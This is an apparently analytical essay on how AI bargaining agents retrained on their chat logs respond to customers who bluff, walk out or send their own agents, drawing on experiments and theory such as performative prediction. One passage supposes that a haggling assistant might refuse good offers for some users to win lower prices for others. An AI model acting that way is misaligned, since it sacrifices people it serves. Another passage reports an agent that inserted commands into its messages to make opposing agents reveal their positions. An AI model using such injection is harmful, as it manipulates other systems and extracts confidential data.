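Surveys suggest that staying away is common. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, though, and a shopper who didn't expect to get what she asked for may not count a refusal as a bad experience. Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence* describes Heather, who chose her gym because she wanted support from real people. If she ruled out other gyms for relying on a bot, those gyms have no record of it.

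Most public complaints about these systems concern bots that won't deal with a problem, not bots that won't lower a price. Samuel Levine, New York City's consumer protection commissioner, described one such bot in the *New York Times*, and the Vietnamese article *Người tiêu dùng mệt mỏi khi AI chăm sóc khách hàng* (Báo Mới) relays his account. After a hotel overcharged him, he spent 25 minutes with its AI system, at one point typing "human" in capitals. It gave him irrelevant answers and offered a discount if he came back. If the hotel scored its agent only on money conceded, it would count this conversation as a success.

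A firm loses a sale when a shopper walks away, but it keeps the money when a customer gives up on a refund. The charity Citizens Advice studied people in the UK who had to deal with essential services, such as banks and energy suppliers, without a human adviser. According to Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot*, which draws on a report in *The Guardian*, 44% had delays in resolving their problem and 14% gave up. If an agent were trained to reduce payouts, each customer who gave up would reinforce its refusals.

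These customers may complain somewhere else. The Better Business Bureau, which collects complaints about companies in North America, received 33,809 complaints related to AI and automation in 2025, up from 22,351 in 2023, according to KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026). More than 90% of the nearly 20,000 reviews mentioning AI since 2023 were negative. People seldom review a chat that went smoothly, and the spread of AI in customer service could account for much of the rise in complaints. Still, a firm that trains only on its chats would miss these complaints.

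### Pressing harder

Other customers stay in the chat and push back. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer, bargaining either competitively or collaboratively, and the participant played the supplier. Two were in a laboratory with business undergraduates, and the third was online with professional negotiators.

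The competitive chatbot won a larger discount and better payment terms than the collaborative one, and it finished negotiating sooner. Its suppliers also matched its style and wrote more insistent and intimidating messages. Suppliers who dealt with the collaborative chatbot trusted it more, were more satisfied with the outcome, and were more eager to deal with it again. These results did not depend significantly on whether the item was routine or hard to source (a "bottleneck" item). This is a little surprising, because a supplier of scarce goods has less reason to put up with pressure.

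The log would record the gains from competitive bargaining immediately, but the loss of goodwill would hurt the firm only later, if suppliers stopped bidding or inflated their next opening price. None of this proves that the suppliers bluffed more, since a person can be both insistent and truthful.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, organised by researchers at MIT, that at first seems to support the opposite conclusion. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained with each other about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job offer. Another model scored each set of instructions for dominance and for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy.

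In the competition, warm agents reached agreement more often than cold ones. They also earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several terms. Among completed deals, however, warm agents claimed less and dominant agents claimed more, which fits Herold and colleagues' finding that pressure led to larger discounts.

The competition can't show how an offended person would react, because both sides were AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the agents a total of 1,550 times, but had not finished collecting those results. People's ratings of how a negotiation felt correlated moderately with the ratings by AI counterparts (*r* = 0.54). Warmth in this study also referred to an agent's manner, so an agent can be warm while turning down a discount.

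A shopper who finds that "I can't afford it" no longer works has a reason to invent something more specific. Suppose the hardened agent still sells the lamp for £75 to anyone who reports a cheaper quote from a rival, and 10 of the 50 honest shoppers really have one. If seven of the £100 shoppers make up a quote, the agent still earns more by conceding than by refusing. If eight do, 18 people report a quote, and refusing them all earns an average of £15.56 each (8/18 of £35), compared with £15 for conceding. With the plain request, refusing becomes more profitable only at 38 bluffers, because more honest shoppers make it.

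If the agent concedes to such a story, the log will contain an example of a rival quote followed by a discount, which an agent trained by imitation will copy. If the agent refuses and the bluffer pays £95, the log will contain evidence that rival quotes are often false. An agent trained on profit would then turn away the ten people whose quotes were real.

### Sending an agent

Because software doesn't get tired of being refused, a customer may prefer to have her own agent argue for her. In January 2026 Pine, a company whose AI agents handle customer service problems for consumers, published a list of the brands its customers struggle with most. The top five were telecoms and internet providers. Pine's customers mainly use the agents to seek refunds or cancel subscriptions (Dorman, 2026, *Consumer friction topped by telecom and travel*).

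Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reports in *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services* that only 8% of online adults use an AI tool in connection with their telecoms services, and 2% use one to complain. Most participants in its research felt they would get the best deal by negotiating with a human.

Writing complaints is easier than haggling, and people already use AI for it in large numbers. *The Guardian* reported this trend at British councils and MPs' offices, according to a summary by UA.News. The head of Lawyers in Local Government said complaints to councils used to average about two pages and estimated that most are now ten times as long.

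Longer and angrier letters do not necessarily work better. The ombudsman columnist at The Points Guy, a travel site, warned that aggressive or legally accusatory complaints can close off goodwill offers. In a deal log, this would appear as strong language followed by a refusal, with no record that the customer's software chose the language.

When both sides use agents, the quality of the customer's agent matters. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over real cars, electronics and homes. The seller knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed.

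Against a strong seller, buyers using GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B paid about 2% more than a buyer using DeepSeek-R1, and those using Qwen2.5-14B paid 1.1% more. Weak sellers lost much more against a strong buyer, taking in 9.5% less on average, and those using GPT-3.5 took in 14.1% less. On a £95 lamp, a buyer might not notice paying 2% more, which is £1.90, but a seller who takes in 14.1% less loses £13.42, or 38% of the shop's £35 profit. A shop whose agent is weaker than its customers' agents therefore has a strong reason to retrain it, even if no customer lies to it.

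The models are now at least a year old, so the exact gaps have probably changed, and how the weak buyers lost money is more useful. Sellers often asked for the buyer's budget early, and many buyers revealed it although they were instructed not to unless necessary. Sellers then raised their offers toward that figure, sometimes above the list price, and the buyers accepted. Buyers with larger budgets also settled sooner. Logs of chats like these would contain the reservation price that human customers keep to themselves, and a retrained agent could learn to ask for it and charge accordingly.

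Weak agents also leave misleading entries in the log. Qwen2.5-7B accepted prices above its budget in almost 12% of cases. A log would record these as ordinary sales, although a real customer might cancel the order when she saw the bill. Other weak buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. If the firm's agent can't recognise such a buyer, the log will record that the customer refused a price that may have been within budget.

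A skilled customer's agent could instead attack the firm's agent. In the MIT competition, the agent that was best at claiming value inserted commands into its messages that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions. It then asked how it was supposed to accept anything worse than what they had revealed. The other agents' ratings put it in the bottom 4%, but a shopper buying one lamp has little reason to care how the shop's agent rates her. If that agent knew the shop had paid £60 for the lamp, the same trick could reveal that figure.

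### What the next log rewards

The table assumes that the firm trains the agent on profit from the conversations in its log.

| Response to a refusal | What the log contains | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the full price | A refusal, then a good sale | Rewards hardening |
| Leaves the chat without buying | A refusal, then no sale | Punishes hardening |
| Gives up on a refund | A refusal, then no payout | Rewards hardening |
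| Never opens a chat | Nothing | Makes refusals look more successful |
| Bluffs harder, then pays in full | A false claim, then a good sale | Rewards refusing that claim, even when it is true |
| Bluffs harder and gets the discount | A claim, then a small profit | Favours conceding only if refusals of that claim earned less |
| Sends a weak agent | High prices, sometimes a stated budget | Rewards hardening |
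| Sends a strong agent | Low prices and long negotiations | Rewards hardening, unless the agent walks away when refused |

The only clear evidence against a harder agent is a sale lost during a chat. Many of the students in Hilbe and colleagues' study refused a profitable but unfair arrangement, which suggests that people will walk out on a harder agent too. But as word gets around, the firm will see fewer of these lost sales, because the shoppers most likely to walk out are also the most likely to stop starting chats.

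The firm can also remove the signal through its choice of reward. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment in which extortionate players earned less from the game than generous ones. Extortion was profitable only after the researchers added a €10 bonus for outdoing a partner. The extortioners' partners often defected in protest, at a cost to themselves, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Rewarding a bargaining agent for its share of the surplus in completed deals would work much like that bonus, because the average would leave out the sales it lost.

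## Holding out to teach the agent

Some of the shoppers who walk out on a harder agent could have accepted its price. A shopper who values the lamp at £100 and leaves when the agent asks for £95 may be annoyed, or she may plan to come back, expecting an agent trained on lost sales to ask for less. The second case would be strategic refusal, which means turning down an acceptable offer to get better ones later.

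Buyers use both strategic refusal and exploitation to get a lower price, but the two have opposite effects on retraining. A successful bluff adds a low-priced sale to the log, which moves the next agent toward refusing everyone. A walkout adds a lost sale at the list price, which moves the next agent toward offering discounts.

A few holdouts can be enough to change what the agent learns. Suppose that of every 100 shoppers at the lamp shop, the 50 who value the lamp at £80 ask for the discount honestly, and 45 of the 50 who value it at £100 bluff. If the agent refuses all 95 requests and the 45 bluffers then pay full price, it earns an average of £16.58 per request. Conceding earns £15 per request, so the agent keeps refusing. If five of the bluffers walk out instead, the average from refusing falls to £14.74, and a retrained agent will go back to giving discounts.

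Each holdout loses £5 today but saves £20 on her next lamp if the discount returns. For someone who will buy one more lamp, holding out is worthwhile if her own refusal has more than a 25% chance of bringing the discount back. Someone who will never buy another gains nothing by holding out.

### Porat's gift-card experiment

*Bargaining with Algorithms* (Porat, 2024) tested whether 1,207 American adults, recruited online, would hold out against a pricing algorithm when doing so could benefit them. In each round, participants received $10 and could use part of it to buy a $10 Walmart gift card. The price started at $7, rose by $1 after a purchase and fell by $1 after a refusal. One in ten participants received the outcome of one randomly chosen round. Nobody could end up with two gift cards, so buying one gave no reason to turn down the next.

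The experiment had seven conditions, with 170 to 176 people in each. In four of them, people played one, two, three or four rounds respectively. They knew that an algorithm set the prices, but not that their own decisions affected it. The other three groups played four rounds and learned in advance that buying or refusing might change later prices. Two of these groups could also stop the algorithm from using a decision. One group made that choice before deciding whether to buy, and the other made it afterwards.

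Participants learned that a round was their last only when it began. In that round, they had no strategic reason to refuse a price they liked. So if people who expect another round buy less often than people in their last round, the difference measures how much people hold out.

The groups did not differ in the first round. In the second, after everyone had seen the price move once, 45% of the people in their last round bought the card, compared with 31% and 27% in the two groups that expected to continue. The gap in the third round, 52% against 45%, could have been chance.

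Part of the reason is that by then most people could no longer gain by holding out. Buying raises the next price by $1, and refusing lowers it by $1. Suppose one round remains after this one. If the card is worth $1 more to a participant than its price, buying earns her $1 now and nothing next time, while refusing earns nothing now and $2 next time. If the card is worth $3 more than its price, buying earns $3 and then $2, while refusing earns only $4. Holding out for one round therefore earns more only when the gain from buying is below $2. In the third round, this was true for only 60 of the 172 people in the four-round group.

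Telling people how prices worked made them hold out more. In the group that only received this explanation, 25% bought in the second round, about 20 percentage points fewer than among uninformed people in their last round. The gap was 11 points in the third round and disappeared in the fourth, when there was nothing left to gain by holding out. The informed group did not hold out in the first round, so people apparently had to see the price react before they acted on what they knew.

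After the game, Porat asked participants for the most they would pay for the card, using a method that rewards honest answers. The average was $5.10. Among informed people whose second-round price was no higher than their own valuation, 55% refused to buy. Among uninformed people in their last round, 24% did, presumably through mistakes or because the stated valuations were imprecise. Holding out prevented some trades that would have benefited the buyer.

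A firm that measured demand from the informed group's second round would conclude that 25% of people buy at an average price of about $6.60, but roughly 45% would buy if they didn't have to consider future prices. Participants who could withhold their decisions distorted the data further. They let the algorithm use about 80% of their decisions, but the same person was 14 percentage points less likely to let it use a purchase than a refusal.

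The experiment made holding out unusually easy. The price changed at once, in an obvious direction, and by a fixed rule much like the one Pactum uses for freight. The study also excluded 385 people who failed a comprehension test, so the sample was probably more attentive than ordinary shoppers. Porat acknowledges that consumers rarely see how their behaviour affects prices and may go a long time between purchases. If a firm retrained its bargaining agent every few months, customers would find this effect harder to notice.

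### Giving up money to train an AI

Porat's participants could earn more by refusing. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) asked in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* whether people would also give up money to train an AI. In their first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds of the Ultimatum game, deciding in each whether to accept a share of $10. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 and came from an AI or another participant. About half knew that their decisions would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

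This group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did. The groups did not differ on offers of $4 to $6, and it made no difference whether the offer came from a person or an AI. In the second experiment, people who trained an AI that only other participants would meet also rejected more unfair offers, so the prospect of personal gain can't be the whole explanation.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same pattern across five experiments. They also found that people who had trained the AI kept up the behaviour when they came back to play again, even after being told that their responses would no longer train anything. The researchers interpret this as a habit. If customers do the same, a firm that announced it had stopped training on their conversations would not immediately see their ordinary behaviour in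 its log.

People gave up very little money in these games. In the first experiment of 2023, the bonus was 5% of what a participant earned in one randomly selected round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was selected, or about 0.6 cents on average. A shopper who leaves without a lamp she wants gives up far more.

The motive is also uncertain. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the team didn't ask participants about their strategies. He suggests that the set-up may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". An AI trained on the decisions would learn to make better offers whatever the motive. But if resentment of unfairness drives the effect, it may be weak in shops, where a £95 price tag doesn't look unfair the way $1 out of $10 does.

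### Models that people don't understand

To lower a future price, a customer has to know which behaviour lowers it. Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2024), in *Strategic responses to personalized pricing and demand for privacy*, compared a pricing model that people could roughly understand with one they couldn't. Both predicted what a person would pay for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5. The first used answers to ten questions about risk, such as whether the person had ever borrowed money to invest, and the second used ratings of ten film genres. The researchers built the models from the responses of 804 people who had no reason to distort their answers.

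About 300 people then answered each survey, knowing that a statistical model would use their answers to set their price. On the risk survey, answers differed from the original sample's on seven of the ten questions. For example, people claimed to care more about the security of their investments. The model's estimate of what they would pay fell by about 9 pence, from roughly £2.17. On the film survey, answers differed on two questions and the estimate didn't fall. Prices were about 9 pence higher with the film model than with the risk model.

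The difference could have come from the mention of a lottery rather than from attempts to influence the price, so Bó and colleagues ran control groups who knew the price was already fixed. Compared with these groups, people who thought they could influence the price changed their answers on four of the risk questions and none of the film ratings. The manipulation was also clumsy. People facing the risk model reported that they expected their income to grow, which would normally suggest they could pay more. This answer did them no harm only because the final model ignored that question.

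These participants were exploiting a fixed model, but the same limit should apply to people trying to shape its successor. Ratings of crime films predicted what people would pay for the lottery ticket better than any risk question did, which few people would guess. The phrases that make a retrained language model concede may be just as hard to guess. Customers who want to influence the next version will mostly have to use the one signal they understand, which is to refuse and leave.

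People do adjust their behavior when they think they know what a system records. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people use a music player that recommended songs. Participants who heard that it mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who heard that it mainly tracked listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they already behaved strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar recommendations. This is close to strategic refusal, but a listener who skips a song loses much less than a buyer who misses a purchase, and sees the benefit within days.

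### Refusing together

Drivers for the delivery company DoorDash have tried to do this as a group. The app offers drivers each delivery at a stated payment, and they can accept or decline. The #DeclineNow campaign urged drivers to decline low offers, generally those under $7, so that the company's software would have to raise them. Bloomberg covered the campaign in April 2021.

Drivers are much better placed than shoppers to influence an algorithm. They deal with the same software many times a day, see its offers immediately, and can compare experiences online. However, a driver who declines a $4 delivery loses that work, and if the payment then rises, another driver may get it. Each driver does best when everyone else declines and she accepts the improved offer. The tactic also fails if enough drivers are short of work, because somebody will take the $4. Outsiders can't easily tell whether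 the campaign raised pay, since offers also vary with distance and demand.

Customers of a shop's agent would face the same problem. In the lamp example, the five who walk out lose £5 each, and every later shopper who asks gets the discount, including those who never held out.

### The ratchet effect

A version of this problem, known as the ratchet effect, arose in planned economies. A factory that beat its production target could expect a higher one the following year, so its managers had a reason to hold back. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyses a planner that doesn't know how productive a firm is and revises the firm's incentives after seeing its output. The difficulty is that the planner can't promise to ignore what it learns.

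The lamp shop can have the same difficulty. Suppose a buyer needs one lamp this month and another next month. She values each at either £100 or £80, with equal probability, and the shop, which pays £60 per lamp, doesn't know which. It asks a price *P* this month that only a £100 buyer would accept. If she accepts, the shop knows her value and charges £100 next month, which leaves her no surplus. If she refuses, the shop takes her for an £80 buyer and charges £80, which leaves her £20. Let δ be the value she puts on a pound next month compared with a pound now. A £100 buyer accepts *P* only if

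100 − *P* ≥ 20δ.

If she ignores the future (δ = 0), she accepts any price up to £100. If δ is 0.5, she accepts prices up to £90. If she cares equally about both months (δ = 1), she accepts only prices up to £80, which an £80 buyer would also accept.

If the shop charges the highest price that a £100 buyer accepts, she buys half the time and the shop makes 40 − 20δ on the sale. Next month it makes £40 from a £100 buyer and £20 from an £80 buyer, or £30 on average. Its expected profit over the two months is

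½ × (40 − 20δ) + 30 = 50 − 10δ.

A shop that ignored the first month's result and charged £80 both times would make £40. Learning about the buyer is therefore worth £10 if she ignores the future, £5 if δ is 0.5, and nothing if she is fully patient.

### Sellers who learn from a patient buyer

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) proves a general result of this kind for a seller who meets the same buyer over *T* rounds. In each round, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. The paper's example is online advertising, where one advertiser may want thousands of ad slots a day and often has no rival bidder.

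Standard learning algorithms aim for low regret, earning almost as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. This guarantee helps little against a strategic buyer. Suppose an ad slot is worth $1 to her and she refuses everything above one cent. The algorithm learns to charge a cent, and its regret is low because, given her refusals, no higher price would have sold anything. Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, the revenue lost compared with charging the best fixed price to a buyer who accepts whenever the price is below her value.

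The size of this loss depends on the buyer's patience. If a gain one round later is worth γ times as much to her, her effective horizon is

*T*γ = 1 + γ + γ² + …,

with one term for each of the *T* rounds. Measuring values on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers prove that for any algorithm the seller might use, some buyer causes a strategic regret of at least *T*γ/12. With γ at 0.9, the horizon never exceeds 10, so the guaranteed loss stays below one sale at the top of the scale, however long the relationship lasts. If γ is 1, the horizon is *T* and the loss grows with every round. Against such a buyer, a seller who uses what it has learned does no better than one who treats each round as a first meeting. The proof covers the worst case, so a particular patient buyer might cost the seller less.

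Learning does work if the buyer is impatient enough. One of the algorithms in the paper starts at the highest price, cuts it by a fixed percentage after each refusal and never raises it. Another works in phases, testing every price for a set number of rounds and then spending the rest of the phase charging whichever earned the most. Longer tests discourage lying, because the buyer has to refuse more good offers before the low price begins. Both results assume that the seller announces its algorithm and keeps to it. A firm that changes its agent whenever the log changes does not do this.

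A buyer can also pretend consistently to be someone else. In *The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark*, Dawkins, Han and Xu study a buyer who chooses false values at the start and always buys as if they were true. The seller has no other information, so it cannot distinguish her from someone who really has those values, and its best option is to price for the person she imitates.

How much profit the seller keeps depends on its costs. If each additional unit costs the same or less to supply, as for a shop that buys every lamp for £60, the buyer can push the profit to essentially zero. If each additional unit costs more than the last, the seller keeps some profit. For example, suppose that supplying *x* units costs *x*² pounds and that the buyer ends up taking ten. She has to pay £200 for them, and they cost the seller £100 to supply, so it keeps £100.

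This describes an extremely capable buyer who knows the seller's costs and never makes mistakes. When unit costs fall with volume, Dawkins and colleagues prove that even approximating the best false identity is computationally intractable in general. Real buyers could still gain a lot from a crude imitation, such as always behaving like someone with £80 to spend.

### Learning rules that lose more than others

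The learning method affects how much a patient counterpart can take. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study a player who knows that the opponent in a repeated game uses a low-regret algorithm. Under mild assumptions, the player can earn close to the Stackelberg value per round against any such learner. This value is the payoff the player would get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the opponent choose its best response.

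A buyer could gain a lot by committing to a maximum price. If a mattress buyer could commit to paying no more than £851, the shop's best response would be to sell at that price, only £1 above its reservation price.

Some learners lose even more. Mean-based algorithms, which include several standard ones, favour whichever action has the highest total reward so far. Deng and colleagues construct a game in which this hurts the learner. In each cell below, the first number is the player's payoff and the second is the learner's.

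| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Player plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0, but the player can do better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, which earns it slightly more than the alternatives, while Middle builds up a large negative total. When the player switches to Bottom, Left soon becomes a losing choice. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but its total is still negative from the first half, so the learner moves to Right, whose total is zero. The player then earns 2 per round until nearly the end, for an average of about 1 per round over the whole game.

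An agent that gives old and new conversations equal weight in retraining could have a similar weakness. A counterpart could behave one way until that behavior fills most of the log, then change and profit while the old records still dominate. Training only on recent conversations would shorten that period, but a counterpart would then need fewer refusals to teach the agent. This is an inference from the game, where the learner updates every round rather than in occasional batches.

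Deng and colleagues also show how to cap the loss. An algorithm has no swap regret if it could not have done much better by replacing one of its actions with another in every round where it chose that action. In the example, the learner would have done better by playing Middle in the rounds when it played Right, so an algorithm with this guarantee couldn't make that mistake for long. Against such a learner, the player can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round, apart from an amount that becomes negligible in a long game.

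The cap also holds for any low-regret learner that has only two actions, such as an agent that can only concede or refuse, and in games where the two payoffs always add up to the same total. Price bargaining is not such a game, because both sides get nothing if talks fail. Even if the cap applied, it would not help the shop much against a buyer who can commit to £851, because her Stackelberg value is already nearly the whole surplus.

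### Crowds of one-time customers

The buyer in these models returns many times, supplies all the data the seller learns from, and understands how the seller learns. Most mattress buyers do none of these things. Amin and colleagues point out that if a new buyer arrives in every round and the seller's behaviour depends only on earlier buyers, nobody has a reason to be untruthful, because a refusal could only lower the price for someone else.

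Unlike holding out to teach the agent, bluffing pays off immediately if the agent gives way within the conversation. (Amin and colleagues' seller names one price, so buyers can't haggle.) In a shop where most customers buy once, the log should therefore contain many more successful bluffs than strategic refusals. The refusals that could push prices down will be rare, and an agent trained on profit will tend to become less willing to concede.

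Holding out may not be worthwhile for returning customers either. If a retraining run uses 1,000 refusals, one more walkout changes the share that end in a full-price sale by 0.1 percentage points. That brings back the discount only if the shop was almost exactly at the threshold, and the chance of that is far below the 25% needed to make holding out worthwhile. The customer would also have to wait for the retrained agent, and she may need the lamp this week.

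Suppliers who bargain repeatedly with a large client's agent fit the theory better. A carrier that is almost alone in serving a route provides most of the evidence about what that route costs, so a few loads can be worth losing if the payment then rises. Personalised pricing has a similar effect. If a firm sets each customer's price from her own history, as Porat's algorithm did, her refusals are not pooled with those of thousands of other customers.

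An AI assistant that haggles with the same shop for thousands of customers could also act like a single returning buyer, even if each customer buys only once. It could gain by refusing good offers for some users, who would go without, to get lower prices for the rest. Training the assistant to maximise its users' total savings could be enough to encourage this, even if its developer didn't intend it. No one appears to have reported an assistant doing so.

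## Whether repeated retraining settles, swings or escalates

If successful bluffs far outnumber strategic refusals, each retraining will tend to push the lamp shop's agent toward refusing everyone. But an agent that refuses everyone gives people no reason to bluff, so the next log will be different. Whether this settles depends on how strongly and how quickly each side reacts to the other.

### The lamp shop goes in circles

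So far, the share *e* of £100 shoppers who bluff has been fixed. To let it respond to the agent, suppose that bluffing costs a £100 shopper £2 in guilt and effort, while an £80 shopper loses nothing by asking. If the agent grants a fraction *c* of all requests, a bluff saves £20 with probability *c*. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile when 20*c* is greater than 2, meaning the agent grants more than 10% of requests.

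The shop's average profit per customer is

17.5 + *c*(7.5 − 10*e*),

so conceding still pays as long as *e* is below 0.75. If each side does whatever pays best against the other's latest behaviour, they go through four states:

| Agent | £100 shoppers | Profit per customer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always concedes | Honest | £25 | Shoppers learn that bluffing works |
| Always concedes | All bluff | £15 | The agent learns to refuse |
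| Always refuses | All bluff | £17.50 | Shoppers give up bluffing |
| Always refuses | Honest | £17.50 | The agent learns to concede |

In the last state, only £80 shoppers still ask, and they all leave when the agent says no. A retrained agent therefore goes back to conceding, and the cycle starts again. If each state lasts equally long, the shop averages £18.75.

If shoppers adapt at once, the shop never meets honest shoppers while it is conceding. It alternates between £15 and £17.50 and averages £16.25, which is less than it would earn by never giving a discount. More generally, if shoppers take *b* weeks to change their behaviour and the firm takes *f* weeks to retrain, the average is

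(21.25*b* + 16.25*f*) / (*b* + *f*).

### The resting point and the value of commitment

The only point at which neither side has a reason to change is when 75% of the £100 shoppers bluff and the agent concedes 10% of the time. The shop then earns £17.50 whether or not the agent concedes, and a bluff gains nothing on average. Retraining doesn't lead to this point, because an agent that always takes the more profitable action will concede to everyone when 74% bluff and to nobody when 76% do.

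The shop can earn more by committing to a policy in advance. If it concedes just under 10% of the time and shoppers know this, nobody gains by bluffing, and the shop earns about £18.25. Shoppers are as well off as at the resting point, where bluffers win 75p per customer in discounts but the guilt and effort of bluffing cancel out that gain. With commitment, nobody bluffs, so the shop keeps the 75p.

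Retraining would undo the shop's commitment. While the shop keeps it, everyone who asks is telling the truth, so conceding every time appears, from the log, to earn £25.

Commitment also isn't always the most profitable choice. The cycle earns more than £18.25 if shoppers take more than two-thirds as long to adapt as the firm takes to retrain. A firm that retrains every three months would earn more by continuing to swing if shoppers needed more than two months to adapt.

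### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the general theory of models that change their own data. In one of its examples, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, and the high rate makes the default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that people produce once the firm deploys that model. For a bargaining agent, θ is the policy and D(θ) describes the log it will generate. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

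PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over data points *Z* from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss, such as profit the shop failed to make. The firm usually doesn't know D, so it retrains. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version repeated risk minimisation:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over *Z* from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, which takes people's reaction to the model into account. In the lamp shop, bluffing and honesty pay the £100 shoppers the same when the agent concedes 10% of the time. Conceding at that rate is stable if 75% of these shoppers bluff, and it is the optimum if none of them do.

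Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can be different models with a biased coin. A feature *X* is either 1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability

½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*.

The model predicts a probability of ½ + θ*X* and is trained to minimise squared error. The coin's original bias is μ, and ε measures how much the prediction changes that bias. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

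Suppose μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.25. A model trained before any deployment would have θ = 0.2, and retraining then moves it to 0.25, 0.2625 and so on toward the stable value of about 0.267. When *X* is 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 76.7%, which matches the coin's actual probability. The optimum is θ = 0.4, where the model predicts 90% for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.170 instead of 0.179, because the stronger prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

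Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 review, also titled *Performative Prediction*, describes this as the difference between learning and steering. A retrained agent only learns, while a shop that commits to conceding 10% of the time is steering, because it chooses the policy for its effect on shoppers.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. Perdomo and colleagues measure that shift with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines at least how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best value. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

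Under these conditions, each retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so the steps shrink and the model converges to a single stable point. If the loss also changes at a rate of at most *L* from one data point to another, the stable point lies within 2*L*ε/γ of the optimum.

If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge, and the lamp shop violates two of them. Its shoppers change their behavior abruptly, with nobody bluffing at a 9% concession rate and everybody bluffing at 11%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar case where the outcome is 1 if the model's number is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The shop's profit is also a straight line in *c*, so it has no curvature and γ is zero. In another of their counterexamples, a linear loss makes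 the model alternate between 1 and −1 however weakly people react.

Gradual reactions from shoppers would not be enough to stop the swings. Suppose the cost of bluffing varies evenly among the £100 shoppers from nothing to £4, so that *e* = 5*c* until everyone bluffs. The agent's best reply is still to concede always or never, and it keeps swinging between the two.

The swings stop if the training objective also has enough curvature. Suppose the firm trains the agent on profit minus 50*c*². The best concession rate is then (7.5 − 10*e*)/100. Starting from an agent that always refuses, retraining gives 7.5%, 3.75%, 5.6% and 4.7%, halving the distance to 5% each time. At 5%, the shop earns £17.75. The most it could earn with these shoppers is £17.78, by conceding 7.5% of the time. A penalty of 12.5*c*² is too weak, and the agent swings between 0% and 30%.

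The condition on ε is sufficient but not always necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scored 18,357 loan applicants, who could adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as how much of their credit they used. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. Of the reaction strengths they tried, only 0.01 met the theorem's condition. A later adaptation of the same simulation still converged at a strength of 25. Retraining a firm's negotiation agent may therefore settle even when the condition is not met.

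### Reactions that build on earlier ones

In Perdomo and colleagues' theory, people's responses depend only on the current model. But a shopper who read last year that a bot gives in to sob stories may still tell them after the bot is retrained. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on both the new model and the previous data. Retraining then converges if ε is below 1/(1 + β/γ), which is always stricter than Perdomo and colleagues' limit of γ/β.

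In their counterexample, memory turns a stable process into an escalating one. Each round, the outcome becomes 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (the model's prediction), and retraining sets the next prediction equal to the latest outcome. If ε is 0.6, predictions starting at 1 rise to 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4 and keep growing. Without the last-outcome term, they would settle at 2.5. Real discounts can't grow without limit, so a bargaining agent would hit some boundary, such as refusing everyone.

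Memory can also make swings smaller. Suppose the lamp shop retrains monthly, and the share of £100 shoppers who bluff moves a quarter of the way each month toward whatever pays best. If the shoppers start out honest, the agent concedes for five months while the shop's profit slides from £22.50 to £17.37. It then settles into a cycle of refusing for one month and conceding for two. Bluffing stays between 57% and 76%, and profit averages about £17.70. A manager looking at monthly profits would see almost no change, although the agent switches between refusing and conceding twice every three months.

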